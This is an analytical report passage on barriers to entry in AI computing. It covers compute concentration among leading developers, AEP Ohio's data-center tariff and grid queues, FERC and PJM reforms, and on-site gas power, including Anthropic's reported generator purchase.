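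Epoch AI found that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months (a factor of 2.3 a year), while computing capacity has doubled every seven months (a factor of 3.3 a year). This implies that computing per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues measured for earlier supercomputers. A newcomer that matched the leaders' power today with two-year-old chips would have about half their computing capacity.

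These trends are approximate. The computing trend rests on ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied the data to reflect measurement error, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The record will also rise unevenly. Colossus 2 is the largest site by computing capacity, although New Carlisle has more power. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

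### Owners and users

Epoch AI lists nine new records for computing capacity at a single site between August 2024 and May 2026. Amazon owned the record site three times, SpaceX and Meta twice each, and Google and Microsoft once each. OpenAI and Anthropic, which customers and investors regard as the two leading developers, owned none of the record sites.

The list of users looks very different. Anthropic is listed as a user of the sites that set five of the nine records, and OpenAI as a user of the site that set a sixth. But the list shows current users, and Colossus 1 set two of Anthropic's five records while xAI was using it for its own models. Anthropic did not rent Colossus 1 until 2026.

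Some entries in the list of users are guesses. Epoch AI is confident that Google owns the chips in Omaha but marks DeepMind's use of them as speculative. Google could move those chips from DeepMind to a cloud customer overnight without any change visible in satellite images.

Both lists matter to a newcomer, because it has to compete with the users' models and the owners decide who gets future capacity. Most of the owners also develop AI. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn about its business from what it rents. But all three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, so they would also lose something by cutting it off.

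OpenAI also depends on the companies that rent it data centers. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified.

Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence through Anthropic Direct, a program in which it leases chips and places them in dedicated data centers. Forlini reports lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years. Partners still secure the land and power and run the buildings. Anthropic gains more control over the chips and has more landlords to choose from, but it does not own the grid connection.

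### How concentrated is AI computing?

The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent, and that the AI labs at Google and Meta had about another 15 percent. Smaller developers, scientific models and the systems that choose social media posts and ads probably used much of the rest.

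These shares depend on how quickly buyers install their chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were in operation, and OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 11 percent of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were in operation, and OpenAI's share would be 14 percent.

The same estimates can be used to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index among the five. The table counts Google DeepMind's "slightly under half" of 4 million as 1.9 million, assigns half of Meta's 2.3 million to its lab, and uses the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for xAI.

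| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9 million | 29.7% | 881 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 26.6% | 706 |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.15 million | 18.0% | 323 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 million | 15.6% | 244 |
| xAI | 0.65 million | 10.2% | 103 |
| Total | 6.4 million | 100% | 2,257 |

The five firms were fairly evenly matched. Their index of 2,257 is what 4.4 firms of equal size would produce, and five equal firms would score 2,000, the lowest score five firms can have. The index is well above the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market, but so is that of any group of five firms.

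This conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the inputs. Anthropic's figure of 1 million is a minimum, and raising it to 1.25 million lowers the index to about 2,220. If DeepMind had 2.5 million, the index would be about 2,430.

The concentration index is much lower when it covers all users of AI computing, not just the five developers. With 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide, the five developers contribute only about 360 points. If no other user had more than Meta's recommendation systems, at about 1.15 million, the rest of the market could add at most 430. The index would then be below 800, which US agencies would not consider even moderately concentrated. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing and Meta about a tenth, and those two shares contribute 725 points before counting Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle.

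Which number is right depends on whether a newcomer can rent the computing capacity that the five do not use. If it can, the relevant market is the whole world's supply, which no single user dominates. If long leases, older chips or scattered small sites put most of that supply out of reach, the relevant market is much closer to the capacity the five use. The index cannot be used to settle this, because it measures how firms divide existing capacity and not how hard it is to add more.

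The index can also change without any construction. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents passed from one of the five developers to another. Applying that transfer to the end-of-2025 figures would raise the index among the five by about 95 points.

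## Do grid queues and utility tariffs favour established companies?

A newcomer that cannot rent enough capacity has to connect its own site to the grid. Grid queues and utility terms make this harder for newcomers than for established companies, mainly because they favour early applicants and companies with strong credit. The price of a connection matters less. One Ohio utility, whose published terms are unusually full, charges a new gigawatt site at least $69 million a year for use of the grid. That annual charge is about 0.2 percent of the cost of building the site.

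### From application to first power

Suppose a company asks for one gigawatt from AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus and large parts of the state. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* requires the company to control a site first, although an option to buy or lease the land is enough at this stage. The company must also state the location, its final demand and how fast demand will grow, and pay a $100,000 study fee.

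AEP Ohio then has 45 to 60 days to study the request. According to its letter to applicants (AEP Ohio, 2025), engineers add the new demand to a computer model of the grid and simulate the failure of every line and transformer, one at a time. If any single failure would overload other equipment, the grid needs an upgrade. The engineers also simulate two failures in a row and check that voltages stay within limits. The study covers only the grid, because Ohio law keeps AEP Ohio out of the power plant business, and the engineers assume that somebody else will build enough plants.

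Local upgrades connect the site to the nearest strong point on the network, and the customer pays part of the cost. Regional upgrades are new high-voltage lines that bring more power into the whole area. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states including Ohio, chooses these lines from competing proposals, and they take the longest to build.

The company next receives two contracts and has 60 days to sign them or lose its place. One requires it to repay all of AEP Ohio's construction costs if, before the power is on, it cancels or delays by more than a year. The other sets how much power it will take, for how long, and from roughly what date. To sign, the company must own the land or have the exclusive right to use it. Any collateral is due within 30 days of signing.

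AEP Ohio submits new demand to PJM only after customers have signed, and PJM starts looking for a regional line only after that submission. A company may therefore have to commit hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone can give it a firm date.

Once the power is on, the company has up to four years to reach its full gigawatt.

### Six to eight years in central Ohio

The study that AEP Ohio finished in November 2025 covered 36 sites with a combined demand of 13 GW. None of them could get power until a new line from Indiana, or something equivalent, was ready in about late 2031. That line would be enough for the first 5.5 GW in the central Ohio queue and 3.2 GW elsewhere in the utility's territory. The remaining 4.4 GW needed a second regional project, with a planning date of 2033.

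AEP Ohio gave the earlier date to whichever company had contacted it first, regardless of the applicants' credit, technology or readiness to build.

Farther south, a customer of another utility, AES Ohio, hopes to start sooner. PJM's *Dayton Supplemental Projects* (2026) lists the customer's request, presented in February 2026, for 100 MW in November 2028 and 400 MW in July 2029, rising to 1,300 MW in March 2032. On that schedule, the customer would wait less than three years for the first power and about six for all of it. But AES Ohio may not be able to meet the requested dates. It expects 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

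Waits this long are one reason to build power plants on site, which IFP, a US think tank, has called the most viable near-term option.

### Why queues swell

It is hard to tell which companies in the queue are certain to build and which are only testing the market. At AEP Ohio's rates, a developer planning a single one-gigawatt site would pay only $400,000 more in study fees to apply to five utilities instead of one. Each utility would then plan for a gigawatt of new demand, making five gigawatts in total. The extra applications are the "phantom" requests that the Belfer Center described.

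The totals suggest that such requests are common. AEP Ohio's parent company, American Electric Power, had more than 180 GW in its queues across several states in early 2026 but agreements for only 56 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP doubles data center pipeline to 56 GW, discusses four active RFPs*. The queued total is about 16 times New York City's peak demand.

Official forecasts might count some projects more than once. Graphic Media Alliance reported that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues AEP's utilities have probably counted some data center projects several times. AEP Ohio disputes this and points out that the state regulator's staff have not challenged its methods.

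Overcounting proposed projects lengthens the wait for real applicants and can make a region look full when it isn't. News From The States reported that central Ohio had 30 GW of proposed projects on top of 4 GW of data centers that had already signed, compared with peak demand of about 4 GW in 2023. AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centers there in 2023.

### AEP Ohio's terms

A large-load tariff is a set of special terms for very big customers. Synapse's *Large Load Policy Guide* (2026), written for New Mexico's regulator, gives two main reasons for these tariffs. A large customer may leave before the utility has recovered the cost of the equipment it built to serve them, in which case other customers pay. The customer may also never use as much power as it asked for.

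Ohio's regulator approved AEP Ohio's tariff for data centers above 25 MW in July 2025. The current version, in the tariff book of AEP Ohio (2026), sets more lenient terms for customers that signed before the tariff took effect than for later customers.

| Term | Signed before July 23, 2025 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum billing | 60% of contract capacity | 85% of contract capacity |
| Contract length | As in the old contract | Ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8 years |
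| Collateral | As in the old contract | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, unless exempt |
| Early exit | As in the old contract | After the fifth year at full capacity, for 36 months of minimum charges |
| Discount for low use at the yearly peak | Existing participants may keep it for now | Not available |

A customer with a four-year ramp can first leave a 12-year contract after year nine. The exit fee is three years of minimum charges, and exactly three years of the contract remain, so the customer saves nothing by leaving then.

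Customers in the discount scheme pay for transmission based on their demand in the single hour of the year when the regional grid is busiest. Their rate is $14.64 per kilowatt a month instead of the usual $6.74, but a gigawatt data center that correctly predicted the hour and cut its demand to 200 MW would pay about $35 million a year instead of $81 million. New data centers cannot join the scheme, no matter how flexible their demand is.

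The ramp can also be expensive for a company that builds in stages. AEP Ohio requires new customers to contract for at least half their final capacity in the first year. If the 1,300 MW customer in AES Ohio's territory had signed with AEP Ohio instead, it would have had to pay for at least 552 MW in its first year while using as little as 100 MW. It could have signed for less and asked for more later, but AEP Ohio would not have had to provide the extra capacity.

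### The bill for one gigawatt

A gigawatt site would connect directly to the high-voltage network. At that level, the minimum bill consists almost entirely of the transmission charge of $6.74 per kilowatt a month, plus fixed charges of $26,800 a month. In a normal year, the minimum is:

- Billed demand: 85% of 1,000,000 kilowatts = 850,000 kilowatts.
- Monthly bill: 850,000 × $6.74 + $26,800 ≈ $5.76 million.
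- Yearly bill: 12 × $5.76 million ≈ $69 million.

The bill is lower during the ramp, because the 85 percent applies to a smaller contracted amount.

| Contract year | Contracted capacity | Billed demand | Minimum bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW | 425 MW | $34.7 million |
| 2 | 650 MW | 552.5 MW | $45.0 million |
| 3 | 800 MW | 680 MW | $55.3 million |
| 4 | 900 MW | 765 MW | $62.2 million |
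| 5 to 12 | 1,000 MW | 850 MW | $69.1 million a year |

The minimum charges total $750 million over 12 years, so the collateral is $375 million. These sums exclude the electricity itself, some small surcharges and the customer's share of local construction.

The minimum bill is the same for everyone, but the collateral depends on the applicant's finances. To avoid posting collateral, a company needs a rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash of more than ten times the collateral, or $3.75 billion in this case. Investment grade starts three steps lower, at BBB- and Baa3, so many companies with investment-grade ratings would still have to post collateral.

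| Applicant | Yearly minimum bill | Collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Rated A-/A3 or better, with over $3.75 billion in cash | $69 million | None |
| Rated A-/A3 or better, with less cash | $69 million | $375 million |
| Investment grade, but below A- or A3 | $69 million | $375 million |
| Below investment grade or unrated | $69 million | $375 million |

An applicant can provide the collateral as cash, a letter of credit from a highly rated bank, or a guarantee from a parent or affiliate that passes the same test. Utility Dive reported that the regulator also allowed a financial sponsor to provide it if the sponsor co-signs the contract. A young company therefore benefits from having a backer that will support its credit.

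The collateral shrinks each year that the customer takes power and pays on time, and would be gone in the seventh year. But a company that signed in early 2026 has to leave it in place for nearly six years before the power arrives. If the company pays 10 percent a year for that money, the wait alone costs about $220 million. A hyperscaler with a high credit rating and enough cash pays nothing, and that difference is a barrier to entry by Stigler's definition.

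The collateral is a modest barrier for anyone who can finance the whole site, because it is a little over 1 percent of the roughly $30 billion that a gigawatt of facility power costs. It is a bigger problem for a developer that hopes to secure the power first and find a tenant and lenders afterwards.

Smaller sites face much lower costs. A 60 MW site, about enough for one training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, would have a minimum bill of about $4 million a year and have to post about $22 million in collateral. The tariff does not apply to sites below 25 MW.

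### What happened to the requests

Companies had proposed 30 GW of projects, but by the September 2025 deadline for paying the study fee, they had asked AEP Ohio to study only 13 GW. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, less than a fifth of the original total, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

AEP Ohio signed contracts for 12.2 GW of data center demand before the tariff took effect, so about 68 percent of its contracted data center demand is on the older, more lenient terms. Those terms bill customers for at least 60 percent of the capacity they contracted for. This lower minimum helps only customers who use less than they contracted for, because a data center using its full contracted capacity pays for its actual peak under either set of terms. It does make spare capacity cheaper to reserve. A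 customer on the older terms pays about $49 million a year for an unused gigawatt, $20 million less than a new customer would.

AEP Texas, which has the same parent company as AEP Ohio, has grown much faster. Its letters of agreement rose from 13 GW in autumn 2025 to 36 GW a few months later, Utility Dive reported, while AEP Ohio's signed total rose from 12.2 GW to 17.9 GW over a longer period. The Buckeye Institute warned in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that Ohio's terms could drive data centers to other states. The growth in Texas is consistent with that warning, but it could equally reflect cheaper land, faster connections or looser commitments there. The tariff also did not stop OpenAI from signing its 10 GW lease in Ohio a year after the terms took effect, although that campus will have its own power plant.

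### Federal rules and PJM

The United States has no single national rule for connecting large customers. States regulate retail service, including tariffs like AEP Ohio's, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting customers above 20 MW. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* lists the resulting questions, including whether flexible customers should have their connection requests studied within 60 days and whether large customers should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

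In June 2026, FERC ordered regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. The law firm Willkie points out in *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) that this approach has limited lawsuits in the past. The orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). But Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026) reports that one commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

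The order to PJM matters most for AI because PJM expects data centers to account for 30 GW of the 32 GW growth in its peak demand between 2024 and 2030. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) found that PJM's terms appeared unjust or discriminatory because they lacked clear procedures for new customers of 50 MW or more. It asked for a standard application and study process, a standard agreement for recovering the cost of upgrades, and new services for customers willing to limit their use at certain times.

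Clear procedures should help newcomers, who have less experience of negotiating with utilities. But FERC also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing deals and to leave time to complete those that are nearly final, so companies that already have a place will keep it.

PJM's own plan allowed it to cut off large customers that did not bring matching new power plants. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A requirement to bring new plants would have favoured companies with the money to finance them.

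On November 16, PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). A shorter study would reduce the advantage of applying early. But it would not shorten construction, and AEP Ohio's study took only two months of a wait of six years or more.

PJM has a separate fast track for new power plants. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* that PJM will consider up to ten projects a year for two years. Each must be at least 250 MW and able to open within three years. Twenty plants of the minimum size would supply 5 GW, a sixth of the expected growth in demand from data centers. The 250 MW minimum favours large energy companies and customers that can sign contracts with them.

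### Rewards for flexibility

Several of these proposals reward flexibility. Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, predicts in the opinion piece *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives* that customers who are ready to reduce their demand will get power sooner.

Newcomers could meet this condition more cheaply than most others. The 0.25 percent cut in yearly consumption that Ostrovsky described equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours. At the server costs given earlier, this would cost a site with a gigawatt of IT power about $16 million a year. A newcomer with few users can pause a training run without interrupting anyone's service. An established developer serving millions of people would have to move their requests to other sites, though it also has more sites available.

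### Texas Senate Bill 6 and the companies' pledges

Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to show that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, provide financial security, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state that might lead them to change or withdraw this one. The disclosure rule targets duplicate requests without charging honest applicants more. New customers must also be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. The law therefore favours companies with good credit and flexible demand, and favours early applicants less than AEP Ohio's queue does.

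Large technology companies have publicly pledged to pay for the power their data centers need, so that households do not have to. In Ohio in 2024, however, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed a utility tariff and supported an alternative that would have shifted more costs to residential customers, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for those customers.

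A voluntary pledge does not bind newcomers, but regulators could turn it into a condition of service. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Energy Department has already pressed PJM to track whether projects open, shrink or disappear, so that the customers responsible for new power plants pay for them. Unlike a company with a single site, a large company can spread the cost of a power plant over many data centers and use the power elsewhere if one project fails.

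| Rule or pledge | Status in early December 2026 | Mainly favours |
|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio's tariff | In force | Early arrival, credit |
| FERC's order to PJM | PJM has filed proposals | Early arrival, flexibility |
| PJM's rule on bringing new power plants | Rejected in October | Size, credit |
| PJM's joint one-year study | Proposed in November | Later applicants, if it shortens the wait |
| PJM's fast track for power plants | Approved in June | Size |
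| Texas Senate Bill 6 | In force | Credit, flexibility |
| Pledges to pay for power | Voluntary | Size |

Local governments can also reject a data center regardless of its place in the queue, and a rejection hurts a company with one planned site more than a company with ten.

### Higher costs for rivals, or fewer speculators?

Large-load tariffs could be raising rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described. Early customers have the lower minimum and get power earlier, and the richest companies avoid the collateral. AEP Ohio lets a customer ask to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, but both must swear that they exchanged no money beyond specified costs. This rule stops speculators from reserving power to resell it, but it also stops a newcomer from buying spare capacity from an established company that would sell at the right price.

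There is little sign that established companies designed the tariff's terms to keep others out. Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed a settlement that Ohio's utility regulator did not adopt. AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff, the consumer advocate and Walmart were among those that backed the rival settlement that the regulator adopted (PUCO, 2025). The three technology companies are unlikely to have opposed terms that they expected to hurt their rivals more than themselves, but a tariff can exclude newcomers even if nobody intends it to.

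Krattenmaker and Salop's first step depends on whether a company can find comparable power elsewhere. That is becoming harder within AEP's territory, because regulators in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have also approved large-load tariffs for its utilities.

If the tariff mainly removes speculators, most of the lost projects should be ones nobody was going to build, and the remaining applicants should get power sooner. The timing of the withdrawals supports the first prediction. About 17 GW of projects withdrew before the study, when applicants had to control a site and pay no more than $100,000. Some may have left because of the collateral required later, but a developer seriously planning a multibillion-dollar site would probably have paid for the study to find out when it could get power.

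Applicants withdrew another 7.4 GW of requests at the contract stage, after they had learned their connection dates and had to commit money. Any genuine newcomers that the tariff excluded are probably in this group. Confirming this would require knowing who the applicants were, whether they had tenants and financing, and whether they signed for the same project elsewhere. AEP Ohio has published totals but not the companies' names or finances. Even with names, it would be hard to separate the effect of the collateral from that of a six-year wait.

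The withdrawals may already have helped the companies that stayed. Companies signed for 4.8 GW in central Ohio, less than the 5.5 GW that the first regional line was supposed to make available there. Applicants with a planning date of 2033 could therefore move up to late 2031, if their sites are in the right places on the grid. New Project Media's account of the February filing gives dates as early as 2030, which would require a regional line sooner than AEP Ohio's study assumed.

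It is less clear who benefits from the freed capacity. AEP's chief financial officer said hyperscalers now account for more than half of the data center demand coming to its Texas utility. If the same is true of the 5.6 GW in Ohio, the tariff will have shortened the queue mostly for companies that were already large.

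## Does building one's own power plants lower the barrier or raise it?

A company that builds a power plant at its data center can skip the grid queue, which in central Ohio means a wait of six years or more. But it has to pay for the plant, wait for the generators and get an air permit. A plant for a gigawatt site costs about $5 billion, which favours companies with a lot of cash. Building is much easier for a newcomer that needs only enough power for one training run.

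### The equipment

The industry calls on-site generation "behind the meter" because the plant is on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Fortune (2026) reported that developers can build such plants without approval from a utility or grid operator. Some sites never connect to the grid. Others use "bridge power", running on their own plant until the grid connection is ready and then keeping the plant as backup.

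Most of these plants burn natural gas, and there are three main kinds of machine:

- Gas turbines burn gas to spin a shaft. Some are jet engines bolted to the ground. The most efficient plants, called combined-cycle plants, also use the hot exhaust to drive a steam turbine.
- Reciprocating engines work like car engines but are far bigger. The larger models can be 14 metres long.
- Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. They have no flame, so they emit much less of the pollution that makes air permits difficult.

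Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) compared these machines in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry. The table gives their figures for the end of 2025.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery | Time to install | Size of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines derived from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 30–60 MW |
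| Small industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks | 5–50 MW |
| Large combined-cycle plants | – | Orders running into 2028–2029 | 24–30 months | Hundreds of MW |
| Reciprocating engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for the larger models | 3–20 MW |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | – | Weeks | 0.3 MW |

The wait for turbines has since grown. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reported in September that the first open production slots were after 2030. Data center developers have turned to engines because utilities compete with them for turbines but buy few engines. Within a year, the number of manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22. The engine maker INNIO plans to raise its annual output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

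SemiAnalysis may be too optimistic about on-site gas, because it argued early on that the approach would succeed. But Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, also found developers turning to engines to avoid the wait for turbines. Her employer, Global Energy Monitor, tracks power plants worldwide and has no stake in the equipment business.

An off-grid plant needs spare generators because it can't draw on the grid when one fails. In an example by Pandey and colleagues, a data center that draws 200 MW has 26 engines of 11 MW each. Normally 23 of them run at about 80 percent capacity. If one fails, the other 22 increase their output, and three more are available during maintenance. At a site in Shackelford County, Texas, that OpenAI will use, the supplier VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power. The extra capacity is mostly for cooling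 on hot days, with a further 10 to 17 percent for breakdowns.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which adds 13 percent to the $38 billion cost of the site. On-site electricity also usually costs more than grid electricity, but the difference is small compared with the cost of leaving servers idle.

### Which options add supply?

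New gas plants and solar farms with batteries both add to the total supply of electricity. According to Earthjustice's *Powering the AI Race*, developers complete solar, wind and battery projects in under two years on average, compared with 2.6 to 4 years for gas plants. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that wants fewer gas plants, and its averages do not show that a data center can run on solar power alone. The Texas Tribune's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* (2025) identified storage as the main obstacle to this, because batteries could not supply a data center around the clock.

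Off-grid solar also has a safety problem. In a short circuit, engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their rated current, which trips the circuit breakers. Solar panels and batteries deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times their rated current, which may be too little to trip them. Holbrook and colleagues note that Crusoe is nevertheless trying to run a site this way.

New reactors would also add supply, but probably too late for a company that needs power this decade. The Texas Tribune reported in 2025 that the first small reactors were ten years from commercial use. Restarting a closed reactor is faster, but the United States has only a few candidates.

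A long-term purchase contract adds supply only if the seller would not otherwise have built the plant or kept it open. A contract for the output of an existing plant that would have stayed open anyway moves electricity from other customers to the buyer. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved such an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center. To protect other customers, the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes if the grid operator asks.

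Existing plants have become more valuable as a result. The investment firm Energy Capital Partners paid $2.3 billion for a group of gas and coal assets in 2025. About five months later, it agreed to sell the three gas plants among them for $3.45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Private Equity Wins Big Flipping Natural Gas Plants in AI Race* (2026).

### Anthropic's deal with OnePWR

In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, had ordered the machines from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic originally planned to buy electricity from OnePWR. In late September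 it instead took over the orders and the work of installing the machines. It did not buy OnePWR or hire its staff, and nobody outside the deal knows where the generators will go.

Both companies declined to comment on the deal, and the newspaper relied on one person for the details. But Hong (2026) points out in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* that OnePWR's bank, Piper Sandler, had already announced a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed "frontier AI lab". The price and type of buyer are therefore fairly certain, but the identification of Anthropic as the buyer rests on the newspaper's source.

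Anthropic mainly bought a place in Caterpillar's production queue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* explains that a new customer would have to wait until Caterpillar could fit another large order into its schedule. Caterpillar makes both turbines and engines, and the six-year wait in the headline fits turbines better. Hong reports that the generators should become available over the next two years. Anthropic still needs a site, a gas supply and an air permit to run them.

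Some of the machines Anthropic reportedly bought may already exist. In February, OnePWR Solutions (2026) announced that it had more than 400 MW of equipment in stock and expected more than 800 MW over the following 24 months. That is about 500 MW less than Anthropic's reported purchase, so OnePWR may have left some orders out of its announcement or placed more later.

The price works out at $2,000 per kilowatt including installation, at the top of the range that Pandey and colleagues gave for engines a year earlier. Anthropic therefore seems to have paid little extra for its place in the queue, perhaps because OnePWR was short of money. Holbrook and colleagues found one buyer who paid a larger premium, taking over a turbine slot at 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent after all costs. If Anthropic needs as much spare capacity as the Shackelford site, 1.7 GW of generators will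 support about 1 GW of IT power.

OnePWR's experience is a warning to small companies. It ordered early and still could not pay for its machines without a richer partner.

### Technology companies in the energy business

The table lists some of the largest moves by technology companies to secure electricity. The companies announced the nuclear deals themselves, and the on-site gas figures come from Holbrook and colleagues.

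| Date | Company | Deal | Size | New supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Microsoft | 20-year purchase from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island | 835 MW | Yes, if it restarts |
| June 2025 | Amazon | Purchase from the Susquehanna nuclear plant until 2042 | Up to 1,920 MW | No |
| June 2025 | Meta | 20-year purchase from the Clinton reactor, starting in 2027 | 1,121 MW | No, but may keep it open |
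| January 2026 | Meta | Deals with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo | Up to 6.6 GW by 2035 | About two-thirds |
| March 2026 | Google | Acquisition of the energy developer Intersect | $4.75 billion plus debt | Depends on what it builds |
| March 2026 | SpaceX/xAI | Permit for its own 41-turbine plant in Mississippi | 1.2 GW | Yes |
| January to September 2026 | Microsoft | On-site generation, including 2.7 GW with Chevron | Over 5 GW | Yes |

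xAI was the first AI developer to rely on its own gas plants. In 2024 it started Colossus 1 in Memphis with rented turbines and truck-mounted engines, which avoided the wait for new ones. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) notes that some of the turbines had no permits and that xAI is still fighting lawsuits over them. For Colossus 2, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site just across the state border in Mississippi. The state let turbines run there for up to a year without an air permit, then approved the permanent plant.

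Google's purchase of Intersect, completed on March 10, 2026, covered only the business that builds power plants alongside data centers. The sellers kept Intersect's grid-connected plants in a new company, IPX Power, which has a portfolio of 4.4 GW of solar and 8.8 GWh of storage, according to One Stop ESG's *Google's Intersect Deal Triggers Spin-Off*. Other customers can still buy from IPX, but they have lost access to one of the few teams that know how to build plants for data centers.

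In September 2025, Meta also applied for federal permission to buy and sell wholesale electricity, which Google has had since 2010. A company with this permission can contract for all of a new plant's output years before it needs the power, then sell the surplus. This would be much harder for a newcomer with one site, because it would have little use for the plant if its data center failed.

Different parties can own a power plant, pay for it and use its electricity. Latitude Media reported that at the Ohio campus OpenAI has leased, the US government will own the gas plant, SB Energy will operate it, and $33.3 billion of Japanese funding will help pay for it. Latitude Media's *Can GenCos solve the data center power problem?* describes another arrangement, in which a utility's affiliate finances and owns a plant for one customer. The affiliate sells the electricity to the utility, which resells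 it to the customer, so households do not pay if the project fails.

A newcomer can use an on-site plant without buying one, because companies such as VoltaGrid provide the machines, run them and sell the electricity under long-term contracts. Nebius, a neocloud, has a ten-year agreement for 328 MW from fuel cells made by Bloom Energy. But these suppliers need customers that banks trust to pay, and they have backlogs. VoltaGrid had about 7.5 GW of orders stretching to 2030 when it raised $1 billion from investors, according to Converge Digest.

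### How much of the planned gas is firm?

The Better Data Center Project and Earthjustice counted 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers. Earthjustice's *The AI Gas Rush* (2026) compares this with US peak demand of 760 GW in 2025. Nine of the projects are for at least 4.5 GW each and, if all nine were built, would be nine of the ten largest power plants in the country.

Builders have started on only about a tenth of that capacity. Martos counted 16.9 GW under construction in August 2026. Cleanview, a market research firm cited by Newsroom America, counted 15.8 GW under construction and 4.9 GW operating as of the autumn. Operating capacity has still grown quickly from March, when Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put it at 2 GW worldwide.

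More projects have ordered equipment. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generators at AI data centers, or 42 percent of the 177 GW. The orders and the 177 GW probably do not cover exactly the same projects, so the true share may be lower. For gas plants of all kinds, Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) reported that two-thirds of the capacity in development worldwide had no named manufacturer.

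An air permit is weak evidence that a plant will open. One Texas developer paid $900 for a permit for a 560 MW fuel cell plant and got it in under a month. Another developer, Nexus, has applied for a permit for 5,230 MW at its Hubbard campus but has contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW. Nexus may build the rest later, or it may have applied for more than it expects to build.

### From the grid queue to other barriers

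Building a power plant takes much more capital than reserving a grid connection, which used to be cheap. Even under AEP Ohio's new terms, a company without top credit has to post $375 million in collateral for a gigawatt, while an on-site plant for a data center of that size costs roughly ten times as much. Lenders want the developer to have a tenant before they finance the plant, and tenants want a credible opening date, which the developer can't offer without first paying deposits on the equipment.

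Hyperscalers also have to pay for their plants, but they can borrow at lower interest rates. If a newcomer borrows at 10 percent and a hyperscaler at 5 percent, the newcomer pays $250 million a year more for the same plant.

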